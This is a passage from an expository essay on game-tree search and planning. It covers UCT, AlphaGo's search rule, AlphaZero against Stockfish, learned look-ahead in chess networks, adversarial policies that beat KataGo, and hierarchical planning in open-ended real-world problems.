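The rule picks the third move, although it has the worst average, because ten visits are weak evidence. If that move's average stayed at 0.45, the rule would pick it 14 times in a row before switching to the second move.

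The bonus comes from a standard inequality in statistics. If a move's results were independent samples between 0 and 1, the chance that its true average was above the total in the table would be at most 1 in 10,000. A move with a low total would therefore be very unlikely to be the best. But the results are not independent samples from a fixed source, because the program keeps changing its choices further down the tree.

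Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial games in which each move had a hidden random value and the sum of these values decided the winner. UCT needed about as many simulations as alpha-beta needed evaluations to settle on the correct move, and the number grew roughly as b^(d/2) for b choices at each of d moves. UCT needed fewer simulations if they accepted a small error rate.

Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger. Pachi, an open-source program, ranked as a 2-dan amateur on an online Go server when running 100,000 simulations per move. These programs tended to seek large, simple territories, which playouts evaluate reliably, and had trouble in fights where only one exact sequence works. Plaat recalls that the method upset researchers trained in minimax, who tried every move because one that looks harmless may hide a deep attack.

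Plain UCT is still wasteful in Go. The bonus for an untried move is infinite, so the program has to try all 250 moves at a position before it can try any of them twice. It has to do the same at each new position further down the tree.

### AlphaGo's networks and search rule

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, used trained neural networks to reduce both the breadth and the depth of its search. Its policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from human games. A value network estimates who will win from a given position. They trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's networks had played against themselves. When they instead used many positions from each human game, the network memorised how the games ended and did not learn to judge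 new positions.

At each position, AlphaGo's search chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result and P, called the prior, is the probability from the policy network. N, n and c mean the same as in UCT. The bonus is now proportional to the prior, so a move that the network considers unlikely gets little attention unless its results are good.

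The table shows the same position as before, with priors added and c = 1:

| Move | Visits | Average | Prior | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.098 | 0.648 |
| Second | 30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.113 | 0.613 |
| Third | 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.495 |

The search now goes to the first move. UCT would have chosen the third move immediately, but here, if the averages stayed the same, that move would not get another visit until the position had received about 770.

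Because the formula divides by 1 + n rather than n, an untried move has a finite bonus, and the search may never try it. A move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.04 after 1,600 visits to the position. Skipping such moves removes most of the tree. If the network concentrated almost all its probability on three moves at every position, the search could cover all combinations of those moves six turns ahead with 3^6 = 729 lines, compared with about 2.4 × 10^14 lines for 250 moves at each turn.

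Priors need some variety to be useful in a search. DeepMind trained a second policy network by having it play against itself. This network played better than the one that imitated people, but AlphaGo was stronger when its search used the imitating network. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

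To judge a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The policy network took 3 milliseconds per position, compared with 2 microseconds for the simple rule that chose moves in playouts.

A tree of whole-board positions also repeats a lot of work. If there are fights in opposite corners, the program has to analyse each one again after every sequence of moves in the other. Modern Descartes attributes AlphaGo's confused play in the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, to this repetition. AlphaGo lost that game but won the match 4–1.

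### How many positions the programs examined

Later programs dropped playouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used a single network for both priors and values and learned only from games against itself. During training it ran 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds. Its successor AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

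| Program | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess, 1997) | up to about 200 million | beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| AlphaGo (Go, 2015) | thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue | beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | about 4,000 in training | beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 2018) | 60,000 | beat Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
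| Stockfish 8 (chess, 2018) | 60 million | lost to AlphaZero |

An earlier match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in 2017, ended with 28 wins for AlphaZero and 72 draws. Critics thought the fixed limit of one minute per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* describes the 1,000-game match, which gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's time, and so examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

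Positions per second are a poor measure of total computation. AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but did much more work on each, because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up the value of the pieces. AlphaZero ran on four processors designed for such networks, while Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues concluded that the match cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. But AlphaZero and Stockfish differed in their evaluation functions as well as their search methods. Stockfish later kept alpha-beta and replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares several versions of Stockfish on an endgame in which AlphaZero was a pawn down but in no danger. Versions 8 and 11 examined about 7.5 million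 positions per second on the test computer, and both gave Black a slight advantage. Version 12, which used a network, examined only 4.6 million per second but correctly scored the position as equal. This one example suggests that much of AlphaZero's advantage came from better evaluation of positions, which a program can combine with either kind of search.

### Current engines

The strongest chess and Go programs still use different search methods. Stockfish uses alpha-beta with a network small enough to evaluate millions of positions per second. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, uses Monte Carlo tree search without playouts and selects moves to examine with a rule like AlphaGo's. Its network predicts the winner, the final score and the owner of each point, so when several moves are about equally likely to win, KataGo can choose the one likely to win by more.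 It also searches a move more when its results have varied widely, and recent versions can share results between different sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

### What convergence guarantees

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, in a problem with a fixed horizon, the probability that UCT picks a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows. This happens because ln N grows without limit, so every move's bonus eventually becomes large enough for another visit. Meanwhile, the better moves receive a growing share of the visits, and the averages approach the true values.

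Their proof assumed that average results settle quickly at every level of the tree. *POLY-HOOT*, a paper on planning with continuous actions, calls this assumption unrealistic because the choices lower in the tree keep changing. It concludes that the original analysis probably does not hold in general, although later researchers proved convergence rigorously for a related method.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a simple problem that shows why. A planner has up to 20 steps, and at each one it can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all the way gives a reward of 1. The best plan is to continue every time, but until the planner has reached the end, every attempt to continue earns less than stopping at the first step.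 UCT therefore keeps stopping at the first step, and tries continuing only when the bonus has grown enough. The same thing then happens at the second step and at each one after that.

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected an error in the original proof and extended it to AlphaGo's rule. With 20 steps, equal priors and c = 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search first finds the reward of 1. (They state 2^2,048, apparently because they used natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) Plain UCT does even worse as the number of steps grows. Exhaustively searching a full tree with two choices at each of 20 steps would mean evaluating only about a million lines.

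This worst case is easy to remedy. Orseau and Munos point out that a program could avoid it by never repeating a finished line. A policy network that strongly favoured continuing would also avoid it. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT does well in Go with a limited number of simulations. But even if Go behaved like the artificial games of Kocsis and Szepesvári, finding the correct move reliably would take about 10^180 simulations, as many as the endings left to examine with alpha-beta pruning in the best case.

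The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the moves a program actually plays are correct. A proof would have to cover every possible reply, and a search with 1,600 simulations examines only a tiny fraction of them. If 900 of those simulations go to one move, that does not give the move a 900 in 1,600 chance of being best. The opponent may have a winning reply with such a low prior that the search never tries it, and the move's average and visit count would then not reflect that reply.

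## What trained networks contribute, and what they miss

A search of 1,600 simulations works in Go only because a trained network supplies candidate moves and evaluates positions. Most of the computation behind those evaluations took place during training, so the program's strength comes partly from training and partly from look-ahead during play.

### Direct and amortised computation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding an answer. Direct optimisation computes a new answer for each case, as a tree search does. Amortised optimisation trains a function on many cases paired with good answers, then applies it to new cases. It is called "amortised" because the large initial computation is spread over many later uses.

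In a situation s, a direct planner searches for

a*(s) = the action a with the highest value Q(s, a)

and starts again in the next situation. An amortised planner has a function f with adjustable parameters φ. Training looks for the φ that minimises the average error between f_φ(s) and the good answer for s, over all the situations in the training data. After that, the planner answers with f_φ(s), which takes the same amount of computation however hard the situation is. A universal plan of the kind Schoppers proposed also does its computing in advance, but a network can answer in situations that nobody prepared it for.

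With unlimited computation, a direct planner finds the best action, and in chess it needs only the rules. An amortised planner has to learn from millions of games, and Millidge argues that it can at best predict the kind of answer its data contain. It may also fail badly in situations unlike any in the data. One reader objected that this argument treats the data as fixed, whereas a program that plays against itself can use extra computation to produce more.

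AlphaZero combines its policy network and search in a loop. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but 600 of the search's 800 visits go to that move. Training pushes the network's probability towards 75%. In similar positions, the network can then immediately favour a move that previously took hundreds of simulations to find, so the next search starts with better move probabilities.

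### How well networks play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained network can replace a chess engine's search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of winning chances, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted winning chances, without examining any replies.

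They also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without search. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.

| Player | Look-ahead by a search program | Elo in their tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | one move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
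| AlphaZero, both networks | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | one move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, both networks | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Search adds a lot of playing strength. By these ratings, AlphaZero with 400 simulations should score about 98% against its own policy network, and Leela about 96% against its own. But more accurate evaluation can replace a lot of search. Leela's value network, with a search of only one move, is rated within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

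The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions used to test it were in its training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost games while programs keep playing.

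The network sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning. When several moves all look certain to win, a player with no plan can keep switching between winning ideas and never complete one. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had estimated winning chances above 99%. So their program did use some search, and everything it learned came from Stockfish's search.

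A trained network can sometimes judge positions that are difficult for search, such as a chess fortress, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side cannot break. A search that evaluates positions by counting pieces still gives the stronger side an advantage at any depth, because the count stays the same. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a position in which the paper's network found the only drawing move and correctly judged the position as drawn.

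*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) rates KataGo without search at about the level of a top-100 European player, although elsewhere it calls it competitive with top professionals. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play by a later version at only 64 visits (simulations) per move.

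Training may not need tree search either. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network by looking only one move ahead. Their method is backward induction with a network in place of a complete table. For each position, the program estimates the value of every possible next position, picks the one that is worst for the opponent, and trains the network towards that result.

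Boige and colleagues checked their value network against perfect solvers for Connect Four and 7 by 7 Hex. Its values were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero-style program trained on the same number of examples, and using them to look one move ahead was competitive with tree search while taking much less computation. No perfect solver was available for 9 by 9 Go, so they added the network to the search of an existing program, MiniZero, which then played better with the same number of simulations. They still found search useful for turning good values into strong moves.

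### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much less search a program needs if it trains for longer. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

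On the 9 by 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15. This trade-off ends when the program no longer searches at all.

Whether it is worth training more in order to search less depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose training takes T units of compute and each move takes s. Ten times as much training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 × T/s moves. If the original training took as much compute as a million moves of play, that is 9.6 million moves. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that will serve many users, but a program that will play only one match should search more instead.

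Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, and was surprised that the two were so close. He reasoned that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might arise.

Strength also grew smoothly with training. Over most of the range, a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes earlier work that found similar growth for Connect Four and Pentago. These are small games, though, and the exchange rate of 10 to 15 comes from Hex alone.

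### Look-ahead inside a network

Even without a search program, a network might still look ahead by learning to work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes the position through 15 layers in sequence. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter at which layer.

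Researchers chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that one network solved but a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the stronger network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect the choice, although nothing happens on that square until White's next turn.

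To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on the altered position, copied its numbers for a single square, and inserted them while the network was processing the original position. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square of the player's next move cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13% on average. The effect was much smaller for most other squares.

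They also found a part of the network that passes information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. They trained a small program to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

The results from Jenner and colleagues are good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but not that it always does. They chose puzzles that require look-ahead and have a single best line. Most of the puzzles began with a sacrifice, and the results were weaker in those that did not. They also did not show that the network compares many lines, as a search program does.

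Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of a longer horizon. The network held some information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although this was much harder to read than information about the third. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, interfering with the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had represented both.

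A network can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, many of them checkmates in two, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in these positions.

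Sandmann and colleagues trace the problem to a learned preference for safe play. In their set of 8,648 such puzzles, 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

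The final layer is still useful overall, since removing it lowered the network's tournament rating from 2,268 to 1,670. Safe moves are usually better in ordinary games, and a preference for them does harm only in unusual positions. A search outside the network can correct the mistake in those positions, because in 97% of these puzzles the network's own value estimate was higher for the right move than for the one it chose. With enough simulations, the full program plays the right move, although the final layer makes the search need more computation.

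Some look-ahead takes place inside the network, so comparing a program with and without outside search measures only what that search adds, not how much of strong play is look-ahead.

### Language models that reason before answering

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, with a fixed number of processing steps for each. This limits how much work it can do before an immediate answer. It can do more by writing out its reasoning, because it can then read each intermediate result and build on it. Millidge describes this kind of reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to reason this way at length.

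Sandmann and colleagues compare these models to AlphaZero. The language model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning by generating possible next steps, much as AlphaZero's policy network guides a search through possible moves. Developers then train the model on the chains that led to correct answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones immediately.

Extra thinking can help a great deal on some problems and hardly at all on others. To see why, suppose a model makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

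| Attempts | Each succeeds 10% of the time | Each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | more than 99.99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

Going beyond 100 attempts gains almost nothing on the easier problem, while even 1,000 may not be enough for the harder one. Training that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 10% would cut the number of attempts needed by about 99%. Jones measured the same kind of trade-off in Hex.

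Without a way to check answers, making more attempts can lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If it makes many independent attempts and picks the most common answer, it will almost always be wrong. In real reasoning, earlier steps affect later ones, so a model can notice a mistake and correct it, or repeat it throughout, but it still needs to recognise a good answer. The rules of Go determine who has won, but many questions put to language models have no such test.

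### Adversarial policies against KataGo

A selective planner cannot check whether the moves it skipped were important, so it may have weaknesses that never show up against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned from their games. The adversary also used tree search, but whenever it was KataGo's turn in the search, it took the reply from KataGo's own network. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

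The first adversary exploited the way the game ends. It secured one corner and left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, passed instead of capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo's area did not count because it still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, after training that took only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

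They trained another adversary against this protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its winning chances at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

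The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the protection against early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but not enough. KataGo is already much stronger than any human player with 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between 82% and 72% could easily be chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

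The adversary is a weak Go player that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. People can learn its method. An expert player on the research team studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

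Search corrected Leela's mistakes in chess more easily because Leela's value estimates usually favoured the right move. KataGo's value estimates are wrong here, and a search that stops before the ring is captured relies on them, so it is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the stones. Those moves may not become urgent until many turns later, after most of the lines it follows have ended.

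### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the attack.

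Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

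| Network under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move by that network | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
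| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, by the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood an adversary trained to break it. The adversary that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. More search nearly stopped this attack, but it did not stop the ring attacks on the May 2024 network or the vision transformer. Because the vision transformer was also vulnerable, convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

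The gift attack relies on the superko rule. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But the recapture is illegal, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves superko forbids, and the sacrifice would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

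In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in Seoul. The Korea Times reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

We can't infer much from the result about how he would do in an even game. At the start of the third game, the handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning and an 18.5-point lead. He finished 7 points below that, so KataGo gained ground during the game. He may have given up some of those points deliberately, since a player who is far ahead can trade points for safety. The 99% is also unlikely to have been his real chance of winning, because at that rate he would have lost at least one of three games only about 3% of the time. The estimate is probably based on both sides playing as well as a strong program from then on.

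In the deciding game, which he won, Shin concentrated on territory and avoided fighting, according to The Korea Times. He did not use a trap like the ring attack. Shin said that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind, which may make it less dangerous in handicap games than a person who does. He also said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had thought before the match that he might need six stones, so the result suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human players is smaller than they believed.

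### Selectivity or faulty training?

Wang and colleagues write that KataGo "must have weak spots" because optimal play in Go is intractable. Weak spots are likely, but they do not follow from intractability, since training might still find a perfect strategy with a short description. Because selective planning skips moves without proving they can be ignored, it cannot guarantee that a program has no weak spots.

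The ring attack seems to work mainly because KataGo's network misjudges large rings, rather than because its search is selective. Amateurs examine far fewer positions than KataGo, yet they can easily learn to defend against the attack. Training also stopped the original adversary without any change to KataGo's search method.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that this fault comes from self-play. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets a strategy it would never choose, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games and fails elsewhere. They found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they propose training on a much larger variety of attacks, though these are difficult to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. They also suggest methods that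 train against a population of different opponents.

In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Bram Cohen argues that better training may not be enough, because these programs keep search and judgement too separate. A person can work out a local fight, find that a group has less room than it seemed to, and use that finding when judging the rest of the board. KataGo's search cannot change its network's judgement in this way during a game. It also repeats its analysis of separate fights, as AlphaGo's search did. Cohen thinks a program that connected search and judgement could play better with much less computation.

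The evidence so far does not show which of these explanations is right. Every repaired network has lost to a new attack, as Cohen would expect, but some of the repairs made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues think that enough further training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Even if a repair seemed to work, a long record of success would be weak evidence that no weakness remained, because professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its weakness to rings.

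## What changes when the problem is action in the world

The rules of Go give a planner a finite list of moves, the exact consequences of each move, a full view of the board, a clear end and a clear score. Someone planning a day, a journey or a business rarely has all of these. Without them, exhaustive evaluation is even less feasible, and it would no longer guarantee a perfect choice even if a computer could finish it.

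### What the rules of Go supply

A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from. A driver can turn the steering wheel to any angle, so the options are infinite, although rounding to the nearest degree usually loses little. A greater difficulty is that nobody supplies a complete list of options. A traveller comparing three trains may never think of taking a coach, and will not discover that option by analysing the trains further.

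Because the rules of Go are exact, a program can work out what position a sequence of moves would produce. Outside games, a planner has to predict what its actions will do. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the first 10 steps of a plan will all go as predicted 90% of the time, and the first 96 steps only 38% of the time. Looking further ahead therefore takes more computation and gives less reliable results. Evaluating every option would find the plan that is best according to the planner's model, which may be a poor plan in reality. Comparing more options can make this worse, because the highest estimate often belongs to an option that the model overrates.

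Complexity theorists have shown that planning is harder when the planner cannot see everything, because it has to allow for what might be hidden. A plan may then also include actions that gather information, such as phoning a shop before driving there, which have no equivalent in Go.

Backward induction starts from the last move, but a career or a company has no fixed last move. The planner has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the situation is at that point, as a chess program does, so the horizon effect also appears outside games. For example, a manager who plans only to the end of the year may skip maintenance because the machines will not break down until spring.

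The lack of a clear score affects training as well as planning. Playouts need a result to average and self-play needs one to learn from, but no rules like those of Go determine whether a day went well. Somebody has to decide, for example, how much money an hour of rest is worth. If they get this wrong, a thorough search will find a plan that scores well but pursues the wrong goal.

### Small worlds

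The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
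| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Under the theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected value. Suppose each egg eaten is worth 1, washing the saucer subtracts 0.2, and the chance of a rotten egg is 5%. The bowl is then worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.70, the saucer 5.95 − 0.20 = 5.75, and throwing the egg away 5, so the cook should use the saucer.

Before doing this calculation, someone had to decide that only the sixth egg was in doubt and that there were only three things to do with it. The table leaves out other actions, such as asking whether anyone wants an omelette or testing whether the egg floats in water, as old eggs do.

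Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. His axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another. To make them consistent, she has to consider every piece of information she might receive, work out how she would respond, and revise any opinions that clash. She can only do this if she knows in advance what information might arrive. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs from Savage to describe a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

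Binmore remarks that a game counts as a small world almost by definition. Yet in a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage wrote that using his principle to play chess or plan a picnic was beyond our power. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen, but nobody can work through it all. A faster computer would help with that, but it would not complete a plan for a picnic, because nobody can list everything that might happen there.

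### Counting the plans for one day

Suppose a person chooses from a prepared list of ten options every ten minutes. After an hour, there are a million possible sequences of choices. After twenty hours, or 120 choices, there are 10^120, which equals Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the visible universe could have performed since the Big Bang.

People nevertheless plan their days, largely by setting subgoals. They might decide to work in the morning and shop in the afternoon, and only then think about which shop to visit first. Computer scientists call this hierarchical planning.

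A day divided into 96 15-minute steps, with ten options at each step, has 10^96 possible sequences. A planner can reduce the search by grouping the steps into four periods, each with four blocks of six steps, and choosing between ten goals or actions at each level.

| What the planner chooses | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| A goal for each of the 4 periods | 10^4 = 10,000 |
| A goal for each of the 4 blocks in every period | 4 × 10^4 = 40,000 |
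| The 6 steps in each of the 16 blocks | 16 × 10^6 = 16,000,000 |
| Total | 16,050,000 |

Suppose a plan has 16 blocks, each with a million possible sequences of steps. Planning all the blocks together means searching 10^96 combinations. If they are planned separately, there are only 16 million sequences to evaluate, which an ordinary computer could do in seconds if each evaluation were simple.

Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) found that one level of abstraction of this kind can reduce a search through n states to roughly √n, and that many levels can reduce it to roughly log n. Because the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, the logarithmic reduction can make the work grow only in proportion to the length. In the example, planning a week by first choosing a goal for each day takes about 1.2 × 10^8 evaluations, less than eight times as many as planning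 one day, although the number of possible sequences rises from 10^96 to 10^672.

These savings depend on good judgement at the upper levels. The planner must estimate how valuable a morning of work would be before it knows what the work will involve, so it needs something like an evaluation function. It also never considers days that do not fit the goals it has chosen. Hierarchical planning is therefore a form of selective planning, unless someone can prove that the discarded goals were worse.

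### When the parts of a plan interact

The total of 16 million is correct only if the choices in one block do not affect the other blocks. In practice, the morning's shopping uses up money and petrol that may be needed in the afternoon.

Some interactions between blocks take little computation to handle. If one block affects the next only through which of five places the person ends up in, the planner can evaluate each block once for every possible starting place. That takes 5 × 16 million = 80 million evaluations, and dynamic programming can then join the blocks. If 20 yes-or-no facts carry over instead, such as which errands are done, each block has about a million possible starting situations, and the total rises to about 1.7 × 10^13. With 100 such facts, it is about 2 × 10^37. If the value of each step depends on the entire sequence before it, in a way that no summary captures, the planner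 may have to go back to comparing 10^96 sequences.

Subgoals can also turn out to be impossible to achieve together. Suppose each of the 16 blocks has a 90% chance of working as planned, independently of the others. All 16 will work about 19% of the time, so a planner that starts over after each failure needs five or six attempts on average. If the chance for each block is only 50%, it needs about 65,000. Keeping the blocks that work and replacing only the others would then be much faster, at about two attempts per block, but this is only possible if changing one block does not spoil another.

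Korf's best case therefore requires that the planner can fill in an abstract plan without going back to change it. In 1991 Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named this the downward refinement property. A large part of the skill of planning is choosing subgoals that have this property, or nearly have it.

### Acting on a partial plan

A planner can start acting before it has planned the whole day. It can choose goals for the four periods, then goals for the four blocks of the first period, then the six steps of the first block. That takes 10,000 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 evaluations, about 6% of the total for planning the whole day this way. The planner can then act, see what happens, and plan the next block with better information.

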